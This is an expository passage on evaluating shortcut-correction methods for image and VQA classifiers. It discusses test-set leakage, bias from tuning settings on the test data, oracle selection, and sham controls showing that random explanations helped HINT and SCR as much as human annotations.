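CFKD's greatest advantage is its teacher, a network trained on a version of the data in which all groups were the same size. If that version also had 800 training images, the teacher was trained on 200 from each group, while the uncorrected network was trained on eight from the smallest. Delzer and Bender also used the teacher to choose the number of epochs, based on feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals whose class had really changed, according to the teacher. For the other methods, they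 had to rely on accuracy on a validation set with two images in each minority group.

They justify the teacher as a substitute for a human expert who can classify even rare cases. This is reasonable for follicles, but with four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, the expert would have to judge 4,000 pairs. Labelling the same images by gender or watermark would take only 1,000 judgements and would give the other methods the group labels they need. In datasets this small, the real advantage of CFKD is that the expert doesn't have to know what the shortcut is.

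DFR had the opposite problem. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender used part of the original training set so that DFR would not have more data than the other methods. In most settings, this left DFR with 32 images that the network already classified perfectly. The loss was close to zero from the start, so retraining changed very little. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second. Withholding new images from DFR for fairness is hard to reconcile with giving CFKD a teacher trained on balanced data.

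Delzer and Bender also suspect that DFR did badly on Squares because it changes only the last layer. But CFKD changed only the last layer too in their experiments, and it raised average group accuracy on symmetric Squares to 94.5%, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The earlier layers must therefore have contained enough information about the square. The difference more likely comes from the retraining images, and DFR might have come much closer to CFKD if it had been retrained on a fresh, balanced set of images.

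Group DRO was also tested under unusual conditions. Researchers normally use it to train a network from the start, but here it was used to repair networks that had mostly memorised their training images.

Other choices also put CFKD at a disadvantage. Besides receiving the true group labels, the two ClArC methods were tuned extensively. For RR-ClArC, the penalty strength alone was varied from 0.1 to 10 million. CFKD ran for a single round, with settings close to those in its original code.

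The study used one uncorrected network per setting. RR-ClArC varied by seven points between two almost identical sets of labels, and only three of CFKD's six leads over the second-best method are larger than that. The study is good evidence that CFKD can repair a network when a competent teacher is available, but weaker evidence that explanations are better than reweighting, because the baselines might have done much better with the data used to train the teacher.

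### When test accuracy can't settle the question

In Follicles, every image had a label for the shortcut, so the researchers could test on all four groups. The ISIC19 skin-lesion photographs also had no planted confound, but Friedrich and colleagues removed the pictures with coloured patches from the test set, so test accuracy couldn't show whether patches still caused errors. Five of the six corrections kept test accuracy within a percentage point of the uncorrected network's 88.4%, while the sixth, RBR, lowered it to 80.3%. Of the 18 scores for attribution on the patches, 16 improved.

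There was also no comparison network trained without the shortcut, so nobody knows how much accuracy a perfect correction could have added. The possible gain may have been close to zero.

After the correction with RRR, a Grad-CAM map for one of the remaining test photographs highlighted its dark corners, a second possible shortcut that the researchers hadn't known about. They left ISIC19 out of their further experiments because of such additional confounders.

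A more informative test would have kept the patches. If both diagnoses occur with and without a patch, comparing accuracy across the four groups would show whether the patch causes errors. If one of those groups is missing, researchers could paste patches onto lesions of the other class, as with the copyright tag and the Ferrari. The pictures would be less natural, but researchers would again control which images contain the artefact. Either way, the result would apply only to patients like those in the dataset, who were all Europeans with lighter skin.

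The same difficulty arises with everyday photographs. Rao guided networks with bounding boxes on PASCAL VOC and on MS COCO 2014, another large collection in which one photograph can contain several kinds of object. Boxes take less work to draw than exact outlines, and Rao reports that the guidance still worked when only 1% of the images had them, as measured by classification scores on ordinary test photographs and by how well the attribution maps matched the boxes.

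Ordinary test photographs can hide a shortcut here too. For example, a network may treat a person as evidence for a bicycle because the two often appear together in the training photographs. They also appear together in the test photographs, so a network that uses the person will do well on them. VOC and COCO are therefore matched test sets when testing generalisation, because their test photographs contain the same correlations as their training photographs.

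Rao therefore used a different dataset, Waterbirds-100, to test the effect of a shift. In its training and validation images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set shows each kind equally often on land and water. Guidance with a few boxes improved accuracy on this dataset. But Waterbirds-100 is synthetic, so the evidence for better generalisation comes from less realistic images than the photographs that make up most of the study.

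VOC and COCO could be more useful than this, because their labels list several kinds of object in each photograph. Before and after the correction, researchers could measure how often a network detects a bicycle without a person, and how often it wrongly detects a bicycle in a photograph with only a person. Such photographs may be rare, but nobody would have to edit them.

### A new hospital

A network that has to work in other hospitals also needs to be tested on images from a hospital outside its training data. Delzer and Bender's tissue test used the same two hospitals as the training data, only in equal proportions. The X-ray experiment described earlier reversed the proportions of PadChest and NIH images, but both collections were in the training data. Both tests measure whether a network still uses the difference between two known sources, but a third hospital's images could have a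 colour cast unlike either.

A correction fitted to two hospitals might not help at another hospital whose images have different colours. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on a single direction in the network's activations, which here represents the difference between the pinker and the more purple images. CFKD's image generator learned from the same two hospitals, so it will probably vary colours mostly within the range it has seen. A network could learn to ignore colour differences within that range and still respond to a colour outside it.

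Camelyon17 also contains images from hospitals that Delzer and Bender left out. Researchers could run the uncorrected and corrected networks on those images and compare their accuracy on healthy and cancerous tissue. The results would be harder to interpret than those from the original hospitals because patients, disease stages and sample preparation may all differ, so accuracy could be low even after a successful correction. Comparing the two networks would still show whether the correction helped. To estimate how much of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the shortcut, researchers would also need a third network, trained on data from the original two hospitals in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated.

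## Using the same data to design and to judge a correction

Images from a third hospital are a fair test only if nobody has used them to design the correction. Researchers use data for three purposes: to find the shortcut by looking at explanations (discovery data), to compare corrections and settings (selection data), and to measure the result (final test data). If they use the same images for more than one purpose, part of the measured gain may be luck, or may depend on knowledge that nobody would have in practice.

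### Finding the shortcut on test images

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups of 24 test images. By chance, its accuracy in the lowest-scoring group will average about 71%. An engineer studies the heatmaps for that group, names a shortcut, and retrains the model with a correction that does nothing. If the new model's errors are independent of the old one's, its expected accuracy on those 24 images is 80%, so the useless correction appears to add nine points. In practice, both models would fail on some of the same difficult images, which makes the false gain smaller. Retraining the model without the correction, using a new random seed, would expose the problem because accuracy would rise just as much.

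Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) described it in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*. A researcher might pick the points in a brain scan that responded most strongly to a stimulus, and then use the same scan to report how strongly they responded. Even if the scan contains only noise, some points will seem to respond strongly by chance. The remedy is to measure the response in data that wasn't used to choose the points.

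A heatmap of a test image can reveal a shortcut by accident, as when Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners in their skin-lesion photographs. Anyone who then corrected for dark corners would need to test the correction on other photographs. Delzer and Bender avoided this problem by clustering the attribution maps of training and validation images only. However, they also used the validation images to choose settings, so when group labels are inferred, a labelling error could distort both the correction and the choice of its settings.

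### Computing directions and masks from test images

The ClArC methods need a concept direction, which is estimated from images with and without the shortcut. If those images come from the test set, the direction will fit their peculiarities. Suppose a layer has $d=512$ activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher labels 20 test images as having the shortcut and 20 as lacking it, but the labels are meaningless. The covariance direction runs from one group's mean to the other's. With $n=40$ images, the difference between the means has a variance of $4/n = 0.1$ in each dimension, so the expected squared distance between them is $4d/n = 51.2$, and the distance is about 7.2 standard deviations.

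The two groups hardly overlap along this direction, even though the labels are meaningless and new images would show no separation. Correlations between real activations weaken this effect. But after a researcher projects out the direction, a test on the same 40 images is guaranteed to show no difference along it.

Masks of test images are harmless if researchers use them only to score explanations. If the model receives the mask as well, it has information about the relevant object's location that it wouldn't have in real use. Viviano and colleagues used masks only in training and tested every network on complete images.

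A test image can also leak into training as an altered copy. Rotated MNIST is a benchmark in which each domain (a separate source of data) contains digits rotated by a different angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that the usual version builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so the training data includes the test digits at other angles. They considered this a leak and gave each domain its own digits. The same leak can occur when a correction adds edited images, such as counterexamples and counterfactuals, to the training data. An original and all its edited versions have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, and so do multiple images of one patient.

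### Choosing settings by their test score

Most corrections have at least one setting to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. If researchers try $k$ settings that are all equally good, the best measured accuracy will exceed the true accuracy $a$ by roughly

$$\text{bias} \approx c_k\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test images and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 settings, $c_k$ is 1.87. With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 minority images, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the best of the 20 settings looks about 8.6 points too good. The table gives the bias in percentage points for other cases.

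| Settings tried | 100 images | 400 images | 1,700 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

These figures hold only if the errors in the settings' scores are independent. But the settings share the same test images, and an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because only the part of the error that isn't shared can make one setting look better than another. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls from 8.6 points to 4.3.

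The garment experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues are a mild case of this problem. The researchers tried five strengths for each objective, trained five models at each strength, and kept the strength with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. In an appendix, they say they tuned the strength on the validation set, but in the main text and figure captions they consistently say they used the shifted test set. The shifted test set has 5,000 images, so at an accuracy of around 70%, chance differences in which images it contains could alone add at most about 0.8 points to the accuracy.

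Differences between training runs can add more bias. If the runs at one strength had a standard deviation of 2 points, the median of five would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the best of five equally good strengths would look 1.2 points too good even with an unlimited test set. Averaging over many datasets wouldn't remove this bias, because the researchers picked the best-scoring strength on each one. Comparing with the uncorrected model wouldn't remove it either, because that model has no correction strength to tune.

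A bias of this size could explain much of the attribution losses' best gain of 1.6 points, but not the 4.8 points gained by training on isolated garments. The researchers selected strengths in the same way on the clean version of the dataset and found no notable gain, so the bias was probably small. The plausibility results are even less likely to be biased in this way, because they come from the matched test set and were not used to choose the strengths.

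Viviano and colleagues kept their validation and test images separate, but reversed the link between shortcut and class in both sets. They did this for the toy dataset and both X-ray tasks. They chose each method's settings with a 20-iteration search and reported results from the epoch that did best on the validation set. Because the test images were new, the scores don't have the bias shown in the table, but they do depend on knowing which link would break and in which direction. The uncorrected network also benefited from this knowledge, because its best epoch on reversed data may have come before it fully learned the shortcut. The measured gap between it and the corrected networks could therefore be too small.

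Delzer and Bender chose settings without such help, on validation sets with the same strong correlation as the training data. This left two images in each minority group in every dataset except Follicles. Suppose one setting gives an accuracy of 70% in such a group and another 50%. The worse setting will classify at least as many of the two images correctly 53% of the time, and a researcher who breaks ties at random will choose it 35% of the time. With 20 images, they would choose it about 9% of the time, and with 50, about 2%.

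Trying more settings makes this worse. A model that guesses on the four images from the two minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying them all correctly. If 20 such models guess independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one will do so and appear perfectly accurate on the groups the correction is meant to help.

Delzer and Bender say that having so few minority images makes model selection unreliable. But they didn't use their test images for selection, so a lucky validation score leads to a poor choice of setting and doesn't inflate the result. Their scores may understate what each method could do with better selection data. Choosing a setting by its test score overstates what the method can do, and readers can't tell from the final accuracy alone which has happened.

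### Exploiting the way the test set was altered

A correction can benefit from knowledge of how the experimenters made the test data, even if nobody has looked at a test image. In the pneumonia task by Viviano and colleagues, the uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.20 on data with the reversed link. Inverting its ranking would give an AUC of $1-0.20=0.80$, which is higher than that of the best correction (0.68) or the network trained without a planted link (0.76). The inverted network would still be using the shortcut, and it would fail on any data where the original link held. If the experimenters had made the link random in the test set instead of reversing it, the inversion would have gained nothing from the shortcut.

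Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that much published work had exploited the benchmark VQA-CP in a similar way. VQA-CP tests whether models answer questions about pictures by looking at the picture. In the older dataset VQA v2, a model can often guess the answer from the first words of the question, such as "Is there a", which usually leads to "yes". For VQA-CP, the questions were sorted into 65 types by their opening words and grouped by type and answer, and whole groups were then assigned at random to training or test. As a result, the frequent answers to a type of question in training are often rare in the test, and the two distributions are roughly inverse.

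The benchmark has no official validation set, and almost all the methods that Teney and colleagues reviewed used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Many also relied on how the data was split, either by design or because their settings had adapted to it. In the paper's notation, a model should learn $P(A\mid Q,V)$, the probability of an answer given the question and the visual input, but many methods in effect learned $P(A\mid Q,V,T,S)$, where $T$ is the type of question and $S$ indicates whether an example is in the training or test set.

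To show how far this could go, the researchers built some deliberately useless methods. One ignores the picture and everything about the question except its type. It counts how often each answer follows each type of question in training, then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and the test reverses the proportions, the method answers "no" 90% of the time and is right in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of cases.

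Another method takes an ordinary trained model and prevents it from giving the answer it scores highest. A third, which is closer to the published methods, pairs training questions with unrelated pictures and penalises the model, with weight $\lambda$, for still giving the correct answer. Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of reporting results from the epoch with the highest test accuracy. They also held out 8,000 questions from the training data as a matched test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

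| Method | Matched, all questions | Shifted, all questions | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, number | Shifted, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Unrelated pictures, $\lambda=5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Unrelated pictures, $\lambda=12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

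The inverted random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.8%, and on number questions, where it was 31.1%. They scored almost nothing on the remaining questions, which have too many plausible answers for guessing to work.

The last two rows show how using the test set to choose a model can lead to the wrong choice. A researcher who picks the weight with the highest overall test accuracy will choose 12, which also beats the best published overall score of 52.0%. Compared with a weight of 5, this gains 4.2 points on the shifted test but loses 5.1 points on matched data and lowers accuracy on the questions that are hard to guess. The higher score comes entirely from the yes/no and number questions, where a model can score well by giving the opposite of the usual answer. At a weight of 5, accuracy on the hard-to-guess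 questions was two points above the ordinary model's, which Teney and colleagues think may be a real improvement in generalisation.

Researchers usually retrained their method on VQA v2 before testing it on matched data, which hid the problem. Yes and no are about equally common in VQA v2, so a method that inverts the answer frequencies has little effect. After retraining, the model with a weight of 12 scored 57.2%, less than three points below the ordinary model's 59.9%, whereas the copy trained on VQA-CP had lost more than ten points on matched data. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same model on both matched and shifted data, and using performance on questions that are hard to guess as the main measure.

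Teney and colleagues also noticed a leak that matters for corrections guided by explanations. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to use the parts of the picture that people had marked as relevant. Only some of the training questions have these annotations, and their answers happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. Some of the gain could therefore come from which questions had annotations rather than what the annotations showed. They knew of no study that had measured this effect. Training the uncorrected model with extra weight on the same questions would help separate these effects, as would replacing the annotations with random ones.

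Careful selection can't repair a test that rewards the wrong behaviour. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured whether correct answers on VQA-CP depended on the relevant parts of the picture. Among the questions with suitable annotations, a standard model answered 14.2% correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly without it, so about seven in ten of its correct answers didn't depend properly on the relevant parts of the picture. Changing the answer frequencies had removed one shortcut but left others.

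### Going back to the same test set

Corrections often take several rounds. A researcher tests a repaired model, sees that it still fails on some group, changes the repair and tests again. Each change depends on earlier test results, which can make the final test less reliable than picking the best of several fixed settings would.

If 101 models guess at random on a two-class task with 400 test images, the best will score about 56% by luck. A researcher could then reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and let all 101 vote. The models would now average about 52% on these images, and the majority vote would be right on about 66% of them. On new images, the vote would be right half the time. The researcher needs only the 101 accuracy scores to do this, not the test images or their labels. Keeping every small change that raises the test score and dropping every change that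 lowers it accumulates chance gains in much the same way.

Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to limit this in *The Reusable Holdout*. Their procedure stands between the researcher and the holdout set, and answers each question, such as how accurate a model is, as follows:

1. It computes the accuracy both on the data the researcher already has and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the accuracy on the researcher's own data. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
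3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it answers no more questions.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. The noise ensures that replacing one holdout example would hardly change the probability of any answer, so the researcher can't learn enough about particular examples to fit a model to them. Questions whose answers agree with the researcher's own data don't use up any of the budget, so the researcher can use the holdout set to answer many more questions than usual.

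The procedure suits shortcut tests less well. If the researcher's own data are matched and the holdout set is shifted, the two accuracies will differ for almost every model that uses the shortcut, which will soon use up the budget. The researcher would need a separate set of shifted data to compare with the holdout set. Small groups are also a problem, because one image in a group of 100 changes the accuracy by a percentage point, and noise that hides the influence of one image would also hide many real improvements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention such noise as an option for their own benchmark, but chose a simpler rule that limits each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

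### Separate data for discovery, selection and the final test

A protocol that closes all these routes could run as follows:

1. Divide the data before anyone computes an explanation. Keep each patient, each original picture and all edited versions of it in one part.
2. Use the discovery data to find the shortcut, draw masks and estimate concept directions. Training images can serve for this.
3. Write down the corrections to compare, the settings to try and the rule for choosing among them. Give the uncorrected model and the baselines the same number of attempts.
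4. Apply the rule to the selection data.
5. Test the chosen models once on the final test data, both matched and shifted, alongside the uncorrected model.
6. If the result leads to another round of repair, treat the final test data as selection data from then on, and find new data for the next test.

When minority examples are scarce, the protocol leaves too few for a precise final test. Suppose the smallest group has 120 images and the model's accuracy on them is 70%. Testing on all 120 would give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Dividing them equally among discovery, selection and the final test leaves 40 for each, which raises the standard error to 7.2 points. The 95% interval would then extend about 14 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to confirm most of the gains in Delzer and Bender's comparison. This split also leaves no minority images for training.

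Dividing the minority images equally between discovery, selection and the final test is rarely best. Discovery may need few of them, because a shortcut is often visible in the majority groups, as with the copyright tag on a fifth of the horse pictures. For selection, researchers can sometimes make minority examples by editing other images, for example by pasting tags onto cars, and save the real ones for the final test. The edits may leave traces, and a poor edit would lead to a poor choice of setting. It would not inflate the final score, though, because the test uses real images.

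Some settings can be chosen without shifted data. Ross, for example, advises choosing the strength of the attribution penalty so that the penalty and the classification loss have similar magnitudes, which requires only the training losses. The resulting strength may not be the best one, but it can't have been tuned to the test set.

Cross-validation is another way to make more use of scarce data. Researchers divide the images into, say, five parts and repeat the whole procedure five times, with a different part as the final test each time. Every image then counts once towards the final result, but researchers must redo the selection in each round using only the other four parts. This works for automatic steps such as tuning a penalty, but less well when a person looks for the shortcut, because someone who notices a copyright tag in the first round can't forget it in the second. The person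 should find the shortcut in a separate set of images, and only the later steps should be cross-validated.

### The case for selecting on shifted data

The protocol doesn't specify whether the selection data should be matched or shifted. Models that use the shortcut score well on matched data, so selecting on such data tends to favour the weakest correction. Shifted data favour the intended behaviour, but an engineer who doesn't know how the world will change may not have any.

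Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much depends on this choice. They studied domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several domains and is tested on one it has never seen. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Each time, they selected from the 20 models in three separate ways, using accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training, or accuracy on images from the test domain itself, which they call oracle selection.

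The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. Accuracy is in percent.

| Selection data | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
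| One training domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was 11.7 points better than ordinary training with oracle selection, which uses images from the test domain, but no better with selection on the training domains. The same 20 attempts could therefore support opposite conclusions about the method. The gain came from knowing what the new domain was like and can't be explained by luck with particular images, because the researchers used 20% of the test domain's images for selection and the other 80% for the final score.

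Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. They reject oracle selection as a valid benchmark because, without limits on access, developers could train on the test domain. But they consider it useful for showing that a method can learn the right features before anyone knows how to find the settings that make it do so. Oracle selection also raised average accuracy by about two points, which suggests that better ways of choosing settings could still improve results.

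This is a reasonable defence of studies like that of Viviano and colleagues, which test whether a correction can work at all. It is especially strong when the correction fails. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, HINT was no more accurate than the uncorrected network, even though Friedrich and colleagues had chosen its strength on the test set. The small gains from the attribution losses in the garment experiments are also more convincing because the selection favoured those losses.

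A positive result from oracle selection supports less, because it shows only that at least one of the settings tried would have worked, and an engineer without shifted data might not have chosen it. It also isn't a strict upper limit, since a wider search might have found something better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed their oracle only 20 combinations of settings and the final state of each network, to limit access to the test domain. They warn that the oracle's results can be too pessimistic because of this limit, or too optimistic because of the access that remains. All methods being compared need the same limits, because a correction with four adjustable strengths has more ways to adapt to the shifted data than a baseline with none. Reporting each method twice, once with settings chosen on matched data and once with settings chosen by an oracle, would separate what the method can do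 from what an engineer could expect to get.

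## Controls that show whether the explanation did the work

Carefully separating the data can show that a corrected model does better on shifted inputs, but not why. A correction usually also adds a loss term, lengthens training, and supplies masks or labels that the uncorrected model lacked. Any of these could raise accuracy on shifted inputs even if the explanation pointed to the wrong part of the image. For example, almost any extra loss term can keep a model from fitting its training data as closely. If the model learns the shortcut less thoroughly as a result, its accuracy drops less when the shortcut fails.

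A sham correction helps to separate these causes. It repeats the correction with a random or irrelevant explanation in place of the real one. If $A_0$, $A_{\text{sham}}$ and $A_{\text{real}}$ are the shifted accuracies of the uncorrected model, the sham and the real correction, then

$$A_{\text{real}}-A_0=(A_{\text{sham}}-A_0)+(A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{sham}}).$$

A study that reports only the left-hand side can't tell the effect of the procedure, $A_{\text{sham}}-A_0$, from the effect of the explanation's content, $A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{sham}}$.

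### Random regions that worked as well as human ones

The best-known sham experiment concerns HINT and SCR, the two methods that use human annotations of relevant regions. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, where answer frequencies are roughly inverted between training and test. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the marked regions had caused these gains.

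Their baseline was UpDn, a standard model that receives a picture as a set of detected regions. The sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v_i$ is the sum of the gradients over that region's features:

$$S(a,v_i)=\big(\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid I,Q)\big)^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the image and $Q$ the question. HINT penalises the model if these sensitivities rank the regions differently from people. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region for the correct answer has even more influence on a wrong one.

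Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn for 40 epochs, then fine-tuned it with each method on the questions that had human annotations. The shams changed only the importance scores. One replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, which trained the model to rely on irrelevant regions. Another gave each region a fixed random score between 0 and 1, and a third drew new random scores every epoch.

They also tried a penalty that uses no regions at all. It trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, while the ordinary loss still rewards the correct answer:

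$$L=\text{BCE}(P,\,y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(P,\,0),$$

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, $P$ the model's scores for all the answers, and $y$ the true scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is the older dataset, in which the answer frequencies don't shift.

| Fine-tuning | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
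| None (baseline) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
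| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Zero penalty, fixed 1% of questions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
| Zero penalty, all questions | 75.7 | 48.2 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human regions and 7.9 to 8.0 with the shams. SCR gained 9.0 with human regions and 9.0 to 9.1 with the shams. The content of the explanations therefore added almost nothing to overall test accuracy. The zero penalty, which uses no explanations, did about as well.

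Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model that simply says "no" less often will score higher. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the corrections work by making the model forget the answer frequencies it learned. This would explain why accuracy fell on the training questions and on VQAv2, where those frequencies are still useful.

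The fall in training accuracy is weak evidence by itself, though. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model which truly used the picture wouldn't need to lose much training accuracy to do well on the test. But a successful correction can also lower matched accuracy, as in the garment experiments. We can rule out the human regions as the cause because the shams produced equal gains.

It is less clear how the zero penalty works. For an answer with true score $t$, the total loss is smallest when the predicted score is $t/(1+\lambda)$. A model that fitted this loss perfectly would shrink all its scores by the same factor and rank the answers as before. The gain must therefore depend on how far fine-tuning has gone, and Shrestha and colleagues report it after the eighth epoch. Another useful control would have been a model that continued training on the same questions with the ordinary loss.

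### Equal accuracy, different answers

Shrestha and colleagues divided the test questions into 5,000 random subsets and averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs. They then compared the variants using Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to have different variances. The p-values were at least 0.3 for all comparisons among human, irrelevant and random regions, and rounded to zero when any of these was compared with the baseline.

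A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal. Welch's test also treats the samples as independent, although both models answered the same questions, so it can miss a small difference that a paired test would find. The size of the differences is more convincing than the p-values, because no sham differed from its real counterpart by more than 0.2 points.

The researchers also measured overlap, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. HINT with human regions overlapped with its shams on 89.7% to 91.9% of questions, and with the baseline on 83.6%. They take this as a sign that the real and sham versions work in much the same way. But the shams overlapped with each other even more, on 93.9% to 96.9% of questions, so the human regions did change some answers. HINT with human regions and HINT with irrelevant ones differed on about a tenth of the questions,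 and each must have been right on roughly half of these. The overlap between two runs of the same variant would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% to 46.4% with the shams. Weakening a prior helps least on these questions, so the human regions may have had some value there. Any such value was small, since the baseline scored 47.2% and the zero penalty scored up to 47.9%.

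Training with human regions also changed the explanations slightly. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as well grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant ones. 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were well grounded, a higher share than with any sham. Grounding improved but accuracy did not, and the same often happened with attribution maps in the image experiments.

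The experiment shows that HINT and SCR didn't need real explanations to improve on VQA-CPv2. It can't show that explanations never help, partly because a model can score higher on this benchmark by abandoning its usual answers, regardless of how it uses the picture.

### A correction that random masks ruined

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with this criticism in mind, and when they ran the sham themselves, the content of the masks clearly mattered. On the shifted questions about computer-generated scenes, VisFIS gained seven points over the baseline, while random masks lowered the score by 3.5 points, from 36.8% to 33.3%. On two sets of questions about real photographs, VisFIS gained 3.1 and 2.5 points, while random masks again left the model below the baseline.

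However, the real masks account for only part of the 10.5-point gap between the real and the sham correction, because the random masks did harm. To see why, Ying and colleagues gave random masks to one of the four objectives at a time and real masks to the other three. The table compares the results with those of each objective on its own.

| Objective | Alone, with real masks (%) | In VisFIS, with random masks for this objective only (%) |
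|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly from the relevant objects alone | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Be uncertain when the relevant objects are hidden | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Align the explanation with the mask | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| Give no importance to irrelevant objects | 38.9 | 44.2 |

Most of the damage came from the objective that hides every object outside the mask. With a fixed random mask, the model has to answer the same question repeatedly without the objects it needs, which presumably teaches it to guess from the question's wording. The objective that penalises importance on irrelevant objects did slightly better with random masks than with real ones (44.2% against 43.8%), so there is no evidence that VisFIS needed real masks for this objective.

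Hiding random objects can improve accuracy. When Ying and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen subsets of objects, with a new subset each time, accuracy rose to 39.1% without any masks from people. About a third of VisFIS's seven-point gain was therefore available without explanations, and 4.7 points is a fairer estimate of what VisFIS added.

HINT and SCR did not clearly beat this simple baseline on any of the three datasets. HINT's only lead was 0.3 points, on the shifted GQA questions about photographs, which is well within the margin of error. These results are consistent with those of Shrestha and colleagues. Their criticism holds for the two methods they tested, but not for every correction that uses explanations.

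### When the relevant object is missing from the input

Another reply is that training cannot ground the answer "cow" in the right object if the network that detects objects for UpDn misses the cow or mistakes it for a horse. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked how often this happens in GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs with detailed annotations. Only 30% of the training questions and 26% of the shifted test questions came with all the relevant information.

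The usual way of turning human annotations into targets creates further errors. It counts a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps enough with the marked one, whatever the object is. Reich and Schultz found that this gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 when they also required the right name and attributes.

They then changed the setup to train on inputs in which they had corrected or added the relevant objects, and to test on the questions with complete information. They did not alter the test inputs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the complete shifted questions.

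| Method | Ordinary training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No grounding method | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

Even with better test questions, HINT trained on ordinary inputs scored about a point below the uncorrected model, UpDn, and SCR scored barely above it. With corrected inputs, all the methods helped, and VisFIS gained 6.3 points over UpDn trained on the same inputs. Reich and Schultz were right to give UpDn those inputs, because the corrected inputs alone raised its accuracy by 6.6 points. Comparing VisFIS on corrected inputs with UpDn on ordinary ones would have roughly doubled VisFIS's apparent gain.

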